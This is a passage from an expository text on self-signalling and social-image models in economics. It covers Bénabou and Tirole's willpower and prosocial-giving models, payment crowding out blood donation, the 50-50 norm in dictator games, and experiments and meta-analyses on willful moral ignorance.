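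Suppose a smoker starts out believing there is a 40% chance that she is strong-willed, and will try again only if she puts that chance at 50% or more. If weak-willed people always held out, a clean record would leave her belief at 40% and she would give up anyway. If they never held out, a clean record would prove that she was strong-willed, so all the weak-willed would want one. In equilibrium, the weak-willed hold out two times in three. Out of 100 people, the 40 strong-willed ones and 40 of the 60 weak-willed ones have clean records, so a person with a clean record has a 50% chance of being strong-willed, which is just enough to keep her trying.

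Memory matters because people would like to forget their lapses. If our 100 people forgot half of theirs, remembering no lapses would be weaker evidence of a strong will, and the weak-willed could hold out only one time in three. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people keep diaries of what they eat or put their spending money in separate envelopes. People can still take the rent money, but keeping it in its own envelope makes it harder for them to forget that they did.

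In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a child whose strict parents make her behave well learns nothing about her own willpower, so she may later lack the confidence to try on her own. But if she has so little confidence that she would not try anyway, they find that outside control does more good than harm.

A single lapse can also lead to a binge. Prelec's example with the news worth 4 shows why, if we take the type to be how much the smoker cares about her future health (a reading he mentions) and have her face the same choice every day without planning ahead. Once she has smoked, she is sure that she doesn't care, so she has no good opinion of herself to protect and goes on smoking. If she abstains, she starts the next day with a belief of 0.75 that she cares, and keeping that belief is worth 3, just enough to make up for the cigarette. She can then abstain day after day, though her opinion of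 herself never improves. Monterosso and Ainslie cite an experiment with placebo drinks in which people's cravings rose because they thought they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had.

### Excuses and compulsion

A sensible rule has exceptions for days when illness or stress makes abstaining so hard that even a strong-willed person should give in. But weak-willed people would also like to claim that today is such a day, and in Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person looking back cannot always tell a good excuse from an invented one.

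If excuses are reliable, she can follow a flexible rule and give in only on hard days. If they are not, she may need what Bénabou and Tirole call a bright-line rule, under which any lapse counts as a sign of weakness. This keeps a weak-willed person from giving in on ordinary days, but it also makes a strong-willed person hold out on hard days, when she would do better to give in. In the worst case, which they call compulsive, the weak-willed give in anyway, and the strong-willed still hold out on hard days just to show that they are not weak. The rigidity then does as much harm as before and improves nobody's behavior. Their examples are misers, workaholics and anorexics, whose excessive self-control comes from a fear of having too little of it.

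This is more likely for someone with little confidence in her will. If she has more confidence, either a strict or a forgiving rule may be an equilibrium. Under the strict rule, she expects to condemn herself for any lapse, so only weak-willed people lapse on hard days and the condemnation is justified. If she instead expects to accept a good excuse, strong-willed people lapse too, which justifies her leniency.

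Some people seem to know that their rules are too strict. Bénabou and Tirole report a study by Kivetz and Simonson in which about a quarter of participants chose a luxury, such as a massage, as their lottery prize over cash worth at least as much. They said they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on something useful, such as the rent. They seem to have been trying to get round their own rule, though this doesn't show that a fear of seeming weak lies behind the rule.

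### Escalating commitment

So far the smoker has only had a belief to protect. In a 2011 model by Bénabou and Tirole, which Bénabou and Henkel describe in their review, people also build up assets whose value depends on their type, such as professional skills or ties to a congregation. They enjoy looking forward to the benefits, and enjoy it more if they have invested a lot and believe the investment suits them.

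Suppose that a lawyer's pleasure in thinking about her career equals the probability that she is suited to the law times the number of years she has put into it. If working late one night raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.75, her pleasure rises by 0.5 after two years in the job and by 5 after twenty. Years later she remembers the late nights better than her reasons for them, and takes them as evidence that she is suited to the law. This makes putting in more years look worthwhile, and the more years she puts in, the more reason she has to protect the belief.

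Bénabou and Henkel mention workaholism, compulsive religious ritual and political activism as possible examples. They say such escalation can leave people worse off over their lives, and call these cases "identity traps". If people unsuited to the law also work late to reassure themselves, late nights become weaker evidence of being suited to it, and everyone needs more of them to feel equally reassured. But escalation can also help when confidence makes up for weak willpower, since a lawyer who believes in her vocation may finish work she would otherwise abandon.

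### Belief, health and later choices

A self-signaller can be read as following CDT and valuing beliefs. Diagnostic utility is the pleasure or pain of a belief, and the act causes that pleasure or pain, as it did for the woman who gave the beggar a coin. The formula for total utility looks evidential because it contains the probability of a type given an act.

The same numbers apply to a smoker who takes no pleasure in the belief, but for whom being someone who will quit is worth 2 because she wants to be healthy at seventy. If her future smoking is already settled, as Prelec assumes, only EDT gives her a reason to abstain.

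Bénabou and Tirole's smoker has another reason to abstain today. Her belief in her strength of will affects whether she tries again tomorrow, so abstaining can improve her health even if the belief gives her no pleasure. A causal reasoner has to count this benefit, so people who are trying to quit can care about precedents without being evidential reasoners. In this model, the smoker's fixed type is her strength of will, and her future smoking depends partly on that and partly on what she believes about it. This probably describes most people who are trying to quit better than Prelec's model does, since few of them think their future smoking is already settled.

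### How an unknown type can affect a choice

In the model, two smokers with the same conscious beliefs act differently because one wants the cigarette more, but neither notices how much she wants it. If they did notice, they would be in the position of someone who has heard the angel. Each would know her type before choosing, and the act would teach her nothing. A smoker who knew she would quit would already have the good news, so she would smoke for the extra 1. One who knew she wouldn't quit would have no good news to gain, so she would smoke for the extra 3.

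Prelec and Bodner reply that the "gut" knows the type but the conscious mind does not, meaning that the strength of a desire affects what a person does even if she cannot report it. This is easier to accept for traits such as generosity than for cravings, which people feel. But a smoker who feels a craving may still have no way to compare it with other people's, and she may not know whether it comes from a lasting appetite or a bad day, just as Tom can't separate his appetite from the attraction of the moment. To the extent that she can tell, the tickle defence applies and she has less reason to signal.

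Bénabou and Tirole avoid the difficulty because their smoker knows how strong her will is when she acts and only forgets it later. They cite research in which patients' ratings of pain during medical procedures differed from their later memory of the whole experience. This supports the idea that we remember intense feelings badly, but it doesn't show that we also forget how weak we were, even if we have an obvious motive to forget it. The smoker's later self knows that weak-willed people sometimes resist in order to look strong-willed later, and she allows for this, so the model doesn't require successful self-deception.

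Both accounts have trouble with long experience. A woman who has been smoking and quitting for thirty years has so much evidence about herself that one more cigarette should hardly change her mind. Prelec and Bodner concede that a lifetime of evidence ought to outweigh the latest act, but they think that people overrate recent performance, for example after giving a bad lecture. They may well be right, but overrating recent performance departs from the rational inference rule, so the rational version of the model seems to work best for people who are new to a temptation or have forgotten much of their past behavior.

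### Nations and firms

Prelec extends the model to nations and firms that act as a single agent. He notes that political arguments often turn a small question into one about what kind of country this is, as in a headline about whether Canada hates its young. A country may not know how committed it is to due process until an emergency tests it. Its values are spread over millions of people, and officials who can see how it makes decisions have reasons to disguise what they see.

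Prelec therefore proposes a new task for decision analysts, who normally help clients find out what they want. The analyst would first identify the hidden value at stake. She would then ask what a society that cared deeply about due process would choose in various situations, and what one that cared little would choose. She would also ask how much the client wants to belong to the first kind of society and how sure it is that it does. She would use the answers to calculate the equilibrium and report what each option would reveal, leaving the decision to the client. Prelec does not want her simply to ask the client what a decision would reveal, because people who already favor an option will interpret it kindly.

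If the calculation gives a pooling equilibrium, the advice amounts to a rule to do the right thing without deliberating for long. Prelec admits that such an analysis would be very difficult, and that people in authority might not accept an outside agency's conclusions.

Who is learning about whom is also less clear for a country than for a smoker. When a government decides to hold a suspect without trial, most of the citizens who draw conclusions about their country did not make the decision, so for the government this may be closer to social image than to self-image. Legal precedents are also more than evidence, because a court that permits one such detention gives later courts a ruling to cite. A causal reasoner would count that effect even if the country learned nothing about itself.

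## Paid and public giving

Someone who smokes alone learns something about herself. A blood donor also shows something to other people, such as the nurse and the colleagues who notice the plaster on his arm. In 1970 the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors could reduce the supply of blood. Payment changes what others can conclude from the gift, so his claim makes more sense if donors care about those conclusions as well as the money, the needle and the lost hour.

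### Signalling games

Economists model this as a signalling game. A sender knows his own type and chooses an act. An observer knows how common each type is but not the sender's type, and she revises her opinion of him when she sees the act. In equilibrium, each sender's act is his best choice given what the observer will conclude from it, and her conclusions are consistent with how each type acts. The same was true of Prelec's smoker, who was both sender and observer.

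The economist Michael Spence introduced such games in 1973 with a model of education. Suppose that an able worker is worth 10 to an employer and any other worker is worth nothing. Schooling teaches nothing useful, and each unit of it costs an able worker 1 and any other worker 2. If employers pay 10 to anyone with six units, an able worker gains 10 − 6 = 4 by going to school, and any other worker would lose 2. Only able workers go, so their schooling proves their ability. The signal works because schooling costs able workers less. Giving blood can work in the same way, since a generous person's satisfaction from helping offsets some of the discomfort of the needle.

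### What a payment does to a gift

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, assume that a person chooses how much to give, a, so as to maximize

(vₐ + v_y · y) · a − C(a) + μₐ · E(vₐ | a, y) − μ_y · E(v_y | a, y)

Here vₐ is the intrinsic value he puts on giving, v_y is how much he values money, y is the payment per unit given, and C(a) measures the time and discomfort of giving. The last two terms represent his reputation. E(vₐ | a, y) is how generous observers think he is, given how much he gave and the payment rate, and E(v_y | a, y) is how much they think he cares about money. The weight μₐ measures how much he wants to look generous, and μ_y measures how much he wants to avoid looking greedy. Both weights are larger when more people will hear about the gift.

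An example shows how a payment can backfire. One hundred people can each give blood once. Half are generous, half are keen on money, and the two traits are independent, so there are 25 people of each combination. Giving has an intrinsic value of 4 to the generous and none to the others. A payment is worth its face value to those who are keen on money and nothing to the rest. The burden of donating is 6 for everyone. Being seen as certainly generous is worth 4, and being seen as certainly keen on money is worth −4.

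Without payment, the 50 generous people donate. Observers then know that donors are generous and refusers are not, so donating improves a person's reputation by 4. A generous person gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 from donating, and an ungenerous one would get 4 − 6 = −2.

Now the blood bank offers 5. If donating still helped a person's reputation as much as before, ungenerous people who are keen on money would get 5 + 4 − 6 = 3, so they would donate too. But then two thirds of donors would be generous and two thirds keen on money, while the people who refused would be neither. The gain from looking generous would cancel the loss from looking greedy. A generous person who doesn't care about money would then get 4 − 6 = −2, so he would stop donating.

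In equilibrium, only the 25 people who are both generous and keen on money donate, half as many as without the payment. Donating makes them look more generous than the rest and greedier by the same amount, so the two effects on their reputation cancel out, and they get 4 + 5 − 6 = 3. Ungenerous people would now get 5 − 6 = −1, so they don't donate either.

| | No payment | Payment of 5 |
|---|---|---|
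| Others see who donates | 50 donate | 25 donate |
| Nobody sees who donates | Nobody donates | 25 donate |

If nobody sees who donates, the reputation terms drop out. Without payment, even a generous person gets 4 − 6 = −2, so payment can only increase donations. When donations are public, raising the payment to 11 brings the number of donors back to 50, but these are the 50 people who are keen on money, and half of them are not generous. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study by William Upton in which payment also attracted new blood donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free.

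In this example, the payment backfires only because people dislike looking greedy. Without that dislike, 75 people would donate. The full model doesn't need it, because there people choose how much to give, and generosity and love of money both vary continuously. The amount a person gives then reveals only the sum vₐ + y · v_y, and observers have to guess how much of it is generosity. If the two traits are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σₐ and σ_y, the share of any difference in giving that observers put down to generosity is

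ρ(y) = 1 / (1 + y² · σ_y² / σₐ²)

Without payment, ρ is 1, and a larger gift means a more generous giver. As the payment rises, ρ falls. If the cost of giving is a²/2 and nobody minds looking greedy, average giving equals the average vₐ, plus y times the average v_y, plus μₐ · ρ(y). The table uses values from one of Bénabou and Tirole's illustrations: an average vₐ of 4, an average v_y of 1, and generosity that varies five times as much as love of money.

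| Payment | Share put down to generosity | Average giving if nobody cares about image | Average giving if image matters a lot (μₐ = 14.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 9 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 20% | 14 | 16.9 |
| 15 | 10% | 19 | 20.5 |

In the last column, any payment between about 2 and 12.6 produces less giving than no payment. A blood bank in this position should either pay a lot or pay nothing.

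Very small payments can also reduce giving if people mind looking greedy and observers know much less about their greed than about their generosity. An unpaid gift reveals nothing about a person's love of money. Once there is a payment, however small, bigger gifts start to look greedy. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why some experimenters have found a sudden drop in effort as soon as they offer any money.

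### Blood donors in an experiment

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested Titmuss's idea by inviting 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Some were offered no money, some about $7, and some about $7 that they could pass on to a cancer charity. Bénabou and Tirole report how many agreed to join:

| | No payment | Payment | Payment they could give to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
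| Men | 28% | 37% | 33% |

They suggest that women care more about seeming caring, to others and to themselves. In the model, people with more of this concern (a larger μₐ) give more when there is no payment and lose more when there is one, so one assumption accounts for both differences between women and men. Greater generosity alone would explain only why more women joined without payment. Women's participation recovered completely when donors could pass the money on, an option that lets them show they didn't come for it.

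This fits well, but the assumption about women is not part of the model. If men had dropped out instead, Bénabou and Tirole could have made the opposite assumption. The groups were also small, with about 40 people per cell of the table if the experimenters divided them evenly, and the rise among men was not statistically significant.

A payment can also put people off for reasons unrelated to reputation. Donors may think it takes money from the charity's other work, so experimenters often stress that payments come from a separate research budget. People may also infer from a payment that the task is unpleasant. Bénabou and Tirole modeled this in 2003, but they think it applies to children and employees rather than to blood donors, who know what they are being asked to do.

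Another explanation, which James Heyman and Dan Ariely argued for in 2004, is that money makes people see a favor as a business transaction. FORRT's *Effort for Payment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a replication of one of their studies with 3,302 participants and classes the outcome as mixed. The new studies confirmed that people respond more to the value of a reward when it is cash than when it is goods. The basic finding that incentives can reduce charitable giving has some newer support. According to FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, a team led by Holzmeister successfully replicated a 2017 experiment on it in 2024. But this does not show which of these explanations is right.

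### Giving with and without an audience

We can test the reputation explanation by varying the audience and the payment separately. If payment spoils a giver's image, it should increase giving less when others are watching. In one experiment, 161 Princeton undergraduates could raise money for a charity by alternately pressing two keys for up to five minutes. The first 200 pairs of keystrokes earned the charity a cent per pair, and later pairs earned less. Some students worked in private. Others knew they would have to tell the group how much they had raised and whether they had also earned money for themselves. Half the students could earn as much for themselves as they raised for the charity.

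| Average pairs of keystrokes for a charity that students thought others approved of | Not paid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 548 | 740 |
| In public | 822 | 702 |

An audience increased unpaid effort by half. Payment increased private effort by about a third, while public effort fell by a statistically insignificant amount. The difference between payment's two effects was significant. So payment seems to have reduced the value of being seen to give, though not enough to prove that it reduced giving overall.

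The students in public could have pressed faster, since 26 students who worked for high pay in a separate test averaged 1,290 pairs. They were not just showing off their speed, because an audience made no significant difference to unpaid effort for an unpopular charity. But if people were working to look good, they should have worked less for an unpopular cause when others were watching. They may not have done so because they were already doing the minimum that seemed polite.

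The experimenters tried something similar at a gym at MIT, where 151 people rode exercise bikes for up to ten minutes and raised a dollar a mile. Paying the riders added 0.56 miles in a private room but made almost no difference on the open gym floor (−0.02 miles). The difference between these two effects just missed significance at the 5% level. The experimenters introduced the payments only in the last weeks of the campaign, so other changes over time may also have affected the results.

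When Switzerland introduced voting by mail, voting became easier, but neighbors could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's finding that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes, where people would presumably have noticed who hadn't voted. They point out that the reform changed both the effort and the visibility of voting, so it is not an example of a reward backfiring.

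Publicity also has diminishing returns. Some people care more about their image than others, so a highly visible good deed may only show that someone likes praise. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that the incentive from reputation grows roughly as the cube root of visibility, so eight times as much publicity would only double it.

When donors look better, people who don't donate also look worse, because beliefs average out across the group, as with the smokers. In experiments with a class at Boston University, students at Berkeley and an online sample, public recognition made all three groups work harder for charity, but it raised participants' welfare in some cases and lowered it in others. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that the ideal subsidy for giving is smaller than the public benefit alone would justify. They also worry that competing charities will demand pointless sacrifices, such as marathons,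 because these are easier for committed supporters to bear.

### Honor, stigma and conformity

How much donating improves a person's reputation depends on how many others donate. Imagine five people whose generosity is 0, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If only the most generous person donates, she looks like a 10 and the others look like a 6, which is their average, so donating improves her image by 4. If everyone but the least generous donates, donors look like an 8.5 and the one who refuses looks like a 0, so the gain rises to 8.5. If their generosity were instead 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the gain would fall from 8.5 to 4 as donating spread.

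People in a group with one unusually selfish member donate mainly to avoid the stigma of resembling that person, while people in a group with one unusually generous member donate for the honor of resembling that one. Bénabou and Tirole mention serious crime as a case of stigma, and heroism and organ donation as cases of honor. When stigma matters most, each new donor increases the pressure on the rest, so the same group may end up with nearly everyone donating or hardly anyone. A payment that attracts a few people can then attract many more. When honor matters most, each new donor makes donating less special, and payment has less effect.

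In these examples everyone wants to look as generous as possible. In Bernheim's *A Theory of Conformity* (1994), status again depends on what others think a person is like rather than directly on what he does, but according to Bénabou and Tirole, people in his model want to seem close to the mainstream. Bernheim shows that many people with different tastes will follow one rigid standard if status matters enough, and that nobody conforms if it matters little.

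We can see why the standard is rigid by imagining an office where most people like grey suits and a few prefer brighter colors. If everyone dressed to taste, someone with a mild liking for blue could seem more conventional by wearing grey. If all the people with mild tastes do this, only those who like blue too much to hide it still wear it. A slightly blue suit then makes its wearer look eccentric, though he would have seemed fairly normal if everyone had dressed to taste. This is a pooling equilibrium, at least among people with mild tastes, and an observer learns little from a grey suit.

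Conformity of this kind can also stop people from learning about the world, not just about one another. *Conformity Concerns* considers people who act one after another, each with some private information about the world. It shows that if they worry enough about their reputations, they ignore this information when they act, because others might mistake a response to the facts for an odd preference. Later people learn nothing from their actions, so the next person faces the same situation.

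People may also conform because their tastes change to match the tastes of people around them. Bernheim and Exley note in *Understanding conformity* that economists usually explain conformity by people's beliefs, while other social scientists also take changing tastes seriously. The two explanations predict different paths towards a common standard, so experiments can help distinguish them.

### Why people give exactly half

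In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, gets money from an experimenter and decides how much to share with a stranger, who has no say. Typically, 20 to 30% of dictators give exactly half. Hardly anyone gives more, and few give slightly less. When dictators are more anonymous, they give less, and fewer give half.

A sense of fairness does not fully explain this. Suppose a dictator with $10 likes both equal shares and money. If he keeps $5.10 instead of $5, the split is still almost equal, and he is ten cents richer. Unless his preferences change abruptly at exactly half, he should keep a little more than half.

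Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, add the assumption that people like others to think them fair. A dictator's type is how much he cares about fairness. Below half, giving more makes the division fairer, so a fair-minded dictator minds it less than a selfish one does, and a larger gift is a sign of fairness. Above half, giving more makes the division less fair, so a fair-minded dictator minds it more. He therefore cannot prove that he is exceptionally fair by giving more than half.

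So the fairest dictators all give exactly half. Anyone who gives $4.90 instead of $5 leaves the group that includes them and looks noticeably less fair. Few people will accept that to keep another ten cents, which explains why so few gifts fall just below half.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested the theory with a version of the game in which chance sometimes overrides the dictator and imposes a small, fixed gift. The recipient sees only the result. Suppose chance imposes a gift of nothing in 25 games out of 100, and 15 of the other 75 dictators choose to give nothing. Then 40 recipients get nothing, 15 of them because the dictator chose it. If chance intervenes in 75 games and the same share of dictators (5 out of 25) give nothing, 80 recipients get nothing but only 5 of them because the dictator chose it, so a selfish dictator can hide behind chance much more easily.

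The theory therefore predicts that fewer dictators will give half, and more will choose the amount that chance imposes, as chance intervenes more often. If the experimenter changes that amount, selfish dictators should change their gifts to match it. Someone who wants to keep as much as possible has no reason to give a dollar rather than nothing, unless a dollar is what chance would have given. In new experiments, Andreoni and Bernheim found that people behaved as predicted "to a striking degree".

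They acknowledge that their theory does not explain everything. When dictators have earned the money themselves, for example, people seem to apply a different standard of fairness, which the theory doesn't specify.

People sometimes also all choose the same act when they want to hide their type rather than look good. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2014), in *Perception Games and Privacy*, describe Alice, who would enjoy a political blog that matches her views but does not want anyone who monitors her reading to learn them. In one equilibrium she reads the blog she agrees with and reveals her views. In two others she reads the same blog whatever her views are, so her choice reveals nothing. Open behavior does not prove that someone doesn't value privacy, because if most people don't care who knows their views, a few who do care may still reveal theirs.

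### Helping without looking

Observers also learn from how a person makes a decision. Suppose a man asks two friends to help him move house. One agrees at once. The other asks how many boxes and flights of stairs there are, thinks about it, and then agrees. Both give the same help, but the man may well feel that he can rely more on the first.

Signalling explains why this can be reasonable. Suppose half of his friends are loyal and would help however large the burden, while the others would help only if it is small. The burden is small (1) in 80% of cases and large (31) in the rest. If everyone checks the burden before answering, 50 loyal friends and 40 others out of every 100 friends would offer to help, so an offer raises the chance that a friend is loyal only from 50% to about 56%.

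Now suppose a friend can promise to help without asking how hard the job is, and cannot back out later. A loyal friend loses nothing by promising, because he would have helped anyway. The others lose an average of 0.2 · 31 = 6.2, because they would otherwise have refused the hard jobs. If the man's trust is worth less than 6.2 to them, they will check first, while loyal friends promise at once. Anyone who asks about the stairs then shows that he is not loyal, even if he goes on to help. If trust were worth more than 6.2, the others would also promise without asking, and a quick promise would no longer show loyalty.

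Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak developed this idea in 2015, and Jillian Jordan and colleagues reported in 2016 that observers trust people more when they help without calculating. The man is right to care about this even though he got the help he wanted, because he will need his friends again when helping him is harder. His friend's questions are evidence of what the friend would do then.

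Calculation can reflect well on a donor. Someone who compares ten charities before she donates may be trying to do more good with her money, and a person who wants advice about giving should probably trust her more for it. She loses trust when observers suspect that she is weighing the good of others against her own convenience. A blood donor who asks about the payment before he agrees to come risks similar suspicion because, although he may only be curious, a person who came for the money would ask the same question.

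People can also suspect donors of giving to improve their image. Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1% of donations, although people consider them the most admirable kind. Both facts make sense if many donors want recognition. A donor who hides her name gives up that recognition, so her gift is better evidence of generosity, but nobody can credit her with it unless they find out. If she tells them herself, she seems to want recognition after all, which is one reason boasting about generosity tends to backfire.

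### The donor's reasoning and the observer's

A donor who gives blood to impress his colleagues is reasoning causally, because their good opinion is an effect of the gift, just as the neighbor's good opinion was in the beggar case. He doesn't have to think that giving blood makes him generous, or even that he is generous.

The donor's colleagues reason evidentially. They cannot change his type and only want to know what it is, so they should ask how likely he is to be generous given that he donated. They treat the gift as an observation, like a passer-by who sees a sprinkler running. This is reasonable even if he gave only to influence them, as long as they allow for the fact that some people give for that reason.

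The donor therefore has to work out what his colleagues will conclude, which depends on what other people in his place would do. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky stress that a person cannot find the best act without considering how others would act.

The donor's reputation depends on what his colleagues believe, whether or not they reason well. If they don't know that the blood bank pays, the money doesn't harm his reputation. But if they learn that secret payments are common, they will begin to doubt every donor, including those who were never paid.

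## The giver who would rather not know

The friend who promises to help without asking about the stairs earns trust because he would have helped whatever the answer. Less admirably, people can also avoid asking because the answer might oblige them to help. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with a variant of the dictator game. The dictator chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. The other player's payoff from each option depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game they are playing.

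| | Dictator gets | Other player gets if their interests conflict | Other player gets if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

According to Bénabou and Henkel, 74% of dictators who knew there was a conflict chose B, giving up a dollar so that a stranger could have four more. Other dictators did not know which version they were in but could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. Only 56% clicked. Of those who didn't, 87% took option A.

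Anyone willing to pay $1 to give a stranger $4 should click the button, because she can then choose B if there is a conflict and A if there isn't. Someone who cares only about her own money has no reason either to click or to avoid clicking. If only such people didn't click, they would make up at most about 26% of dictators, but 44% didn't click. But only 32 dictators had the button and only 19 faced the open conflict, so the gap of 18 percentage points amounts to about six people.

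Nearly all the dictators who stayed ignorant took A, but we learn little from that. For someone who hasn't looked, B costs a dollar and does no good on average, since the other player can expect $3 from either option. Even a very generous person should take A in that position, so if these dictators revealed anything bad about themselves, it was by not looking.

### Why ignorance doesn't give the game away

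That makes it puzzling how ignorance could protect anyone's self-image. A dictator who avoids the button knows that she avoided it, and she should draw the obvious conclusion. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, a paper they published in revised form in 2017, show that ignorance can work even if she does. In their model, a person's utility is

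a · (θW − c) − k · I + μ · E(θ | what she learned and did)

Here a is 1 if she makes a sacrifice and 0 if she doesn't, c is its cost to her, and W is the good it does, which may be zero. Her type θ is how much she cares about that good. I is 1 if she looks and 0 if she doesn't, and k is the cost of looking. The last term is her self-image, which is how altruistic she will judge herself to be, multiplied by the weight μ she gives it. As in Prelec and Bodner's model, one part of her acts on her type while another has to infer it. The model also includes some people who care about neither the good they do nor their image.

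Suppose that of 100 dictators, 40 are generous, 40 are lukewarm and 20 care only about money. Dictators in the first two groups value being sure they are generous at $1, being sure they are lukewarm at 80 cents, and being sure they are selfish at nothing. When there is a conflict, a generous dictator prefers B for its own sake. A lukewarm dictator gets some satisfaction from helping, but B still leaves her 60 cents worse off, not counting the effect on her self-image.

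If everyone can see the conflict, 80 people choose B. The lukewarm choose it too because half the people who choose it are generous, and being in that group gives them a self-image worth 90 cents. After subtracting 60 cents, they are still 30 cents ahead, whereas choosing A would show that they were selfish.

Now add the button. The generous look, and so do half of the selfish, out of idle curiosity. The lukewarm don't.

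| What a dictator did | Who does this | Value of the resulting self-image |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't look | 40 lukewarm, 10 selfish | 64 cents |
| Looked, found no conflict, took A | Generous and selfish, four to one | 80 cents |
| Looked, found a conflict, chose B | Only the generous | $1 |
| Looked, found a conflict, took A | Only the selfish | Nothing |

A lukewarm dictator gets 64 cents if she doesn't look. If she looks, she has an even chance of finding no conflict, which is worth 80 cents. If she finds one, her best choice is B, which is worth $1 − 60 cents = 40 cents. Looking is worth 60 cents on average, so she doesn't press the button. When there is a conflict, only 40 people now help instead of 80.

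Ignorance damages her self-image, because she can no longer think she is generous. But knowingly taking the dollar would damage it much more. Grossman and van der Weele point out that an ignorant person can credibly say she would have behaved well if she had known. In our example, 40 of the 50 people who didn't look would have done so.

The equilibrium exists only if a conflict is likely enough. If the probability of a conflict were 20% instead of 50%, looking would be worth 72 cents, and the lukewarm dictator would click, hoping to appear generous without giving up any money.

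The dictator's 64 cents result from not looking, so even a causal reasoner might pay to stay ignorant. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, only a follower of EDT would pay not to see inside the box. If the dictator cared about being altruistic and not about what she believes, only EDT would give her a reason not to press the button.

### Testing the model

Grossman and van der Weele let some dictators look at information about the other player before choosing, and others only after they had said what they would do in each version of the game. More people looked afterwards, when the information could no longer affect their choice. This is hard to explain if people care only about outcomes, but it fits the model, in which people gain nothing by staying ignorant once they have made the moral choice. In a second experiment, which varied the price of looking, people avoided the information more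 often as the price rose. Some also paid to avoid it, which curiosity can't explain, although it might explain why people looked afterwards in the first experiment.

Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech measured how much people will pay to avoid information. In their experiment, which Bénabou and Henkel describe, an envelope held either a $10 donation to charity or nothing. Participants could open it before deciding whether to donate its contents or take about $2.50 for themselves. Slightly less than half left it closed when opening was free. About 30% left it closed when doing so cost 10 cents, and about 70% did when opening it cost 10 cents. So some people will pay to stay ignorant, but a 10-cent charge on either option changes what many people choose.

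Other tests of self-signalling have found no significant effect. A generous choice that will take effect only one time in three costs less on average, but people should learn almost as much about themselves from making it, so they should make it more often. Grossman found only a small and statistically insignificant increase. In another experiment, participants made a donation decision and then received a bracelet, and some earned a bonus for bringing it back intact two weeks later. People who expect a bracelet to remind them of their decision should take more care to decide well, but those who expected to keep it were no more generous.

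### How common willful ignorance is

*Ignorance by choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. It found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that the chance to avoid it reduced altruistic behavior by 15.6 percentage points.

These two figures give a rough estimate of who stays ignorant. Suppose that everyone who avoids the information then acts selfishly, and that those who look behave as they would have done anyway. Then about 16 of the 40 avoiders would have been altruistic if they had known the facts, and the other 24 would have been selfish regardless. Selfish people would therefore account for most of the avoidance, but not all of it. Bénabou and Henkel also cite experiments in which some of the same people who chose generously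 with full information avoided it when they could.

Rates of ignorance vary widely between studies. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found rates from 16% to 73% in 14 published studies, with a median of 44%. They also list studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some about donations. Sliwa noted in a press release about the meta-analysis that its studies all took place in American or Western European laboratories or online, although Grossman and Hua mention newer evidence from other cultures.

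Small details of the design greatly affect how many people stay ignorant. In the original game, a dictator who does nothing stays ignorant. Grossman found that fewer people avoided the information when they had to actively choose whether to look, and hardly anyone did when they had to click to stay ignorant. One interpretation is that it's harder to make excuses for ignorance one has chosen, and another is that many people just go along with the default. Laziness can't be the whole explanation, because people readily overcome the default when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice. But in one study, putting the button for revealing the information and the choice of option on separate screens also reduced ignorance substantially, which suggests that some people on the single screen hadn't thought about the button.

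One of Grossman and Hua's findings seems to contradict the model. They report that ignorance is less morally troubling when a selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone, which should make people more willing to stay ignorant. Our lukewarm dictator was instead more willing to look when the risk of conflict was low, because looking was then a cheap way to improve her self-image. Real dictators may worry more about the harm they could do, and less about how a lucky result would affect their self-image, than the model assumes.

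### Removing the audience

To show that people care about self-image, an experimenter has to make sure they aren't trying to impress anyone else. In the original game, the dictators were anonymous to one another, but the experimenters could link choices to people when paying them. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a double-blind procedure, in which not even the experimenter can make that link. They confirmed the original findings, and 53% of their participants avoided the information.

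A double-blind procedure doesn't address confusion or inattention. In one study, 22% of participants misunderstood something important about even the ordinary dictator game. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler controlled for both by giving the dictator's payoff to a third person. The button, the instructions and the effect on the other player stayed the same, but the dictator no longer had anything to gain from ignorance. People who fail to click because they are confused or inattentive should fail to click in this version too.

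In Exley and Kessler's versions of the original game, 62% to 73% of people avoided the information. Fewer did so when the money went to a third person, but most of the avoidance remained. Exley and Kessler concluded that self-image accounts for 19% to 34% of the avoidance. If the same shares applied to the 40% in the meta-analysis, self-image would explain the ignorance of only 8 to 14 people in 100.

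That may be an underestimate, because a dictator with no money at stake has less reason to pay attention to the game and may overlook the button more often than if she were playing for herself. Still, the result shows that the headline figure of 40% is a poor measure of how many people stay ignorant to protect their self-image.

Other evidence also suggests that inattention isn't a complete explanation. When three teams let dictators avoid information about their own payoffs, or about both players' payoffs, far fewer did so than when the information was only about the other player's. People are more interested in their own money, so this doesn't prove that they avoid learning the other player's payoff on purpose. The experiments in which people paid to stay ignorant are more convincing, because someone who hadn't noticed that they could reveal the payoff wouldn't pay to keep it hidden.

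### Excuses and bad memories

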